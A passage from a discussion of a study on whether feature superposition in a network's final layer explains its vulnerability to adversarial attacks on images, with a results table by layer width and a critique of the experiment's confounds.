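|---|---|---|---|
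| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The paper uses these results to rule out the rival explanation that narrow layers make a network worse at everything. Accuracy on degraded images falls along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays low at every width.

Overlap in the last layer helps predict which other logits an attack will move, but it does not explain why these networks are so vulnerable. As the width increased from 2 to 10, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack at a width of 2, and 15% at a width of 10.

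Superposition in earlier layers might still explain the vulnerability, since the experiment changed only the layer before the logits. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary, and they expect other weaknesses to matter more in some networks. The attack budget may also have been too large to reveal a difference, because almost all the attacks succeeded.

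Changing the width also changes how much information can reach the logits, so it does not isolate the effect of overlap. A cleaner experiment would keep the width at ten and, during training, force the class vectors apart in some networks and together in others. If overlap in this layer matters, fooling the networks with separated vectors should take larger perturbations.
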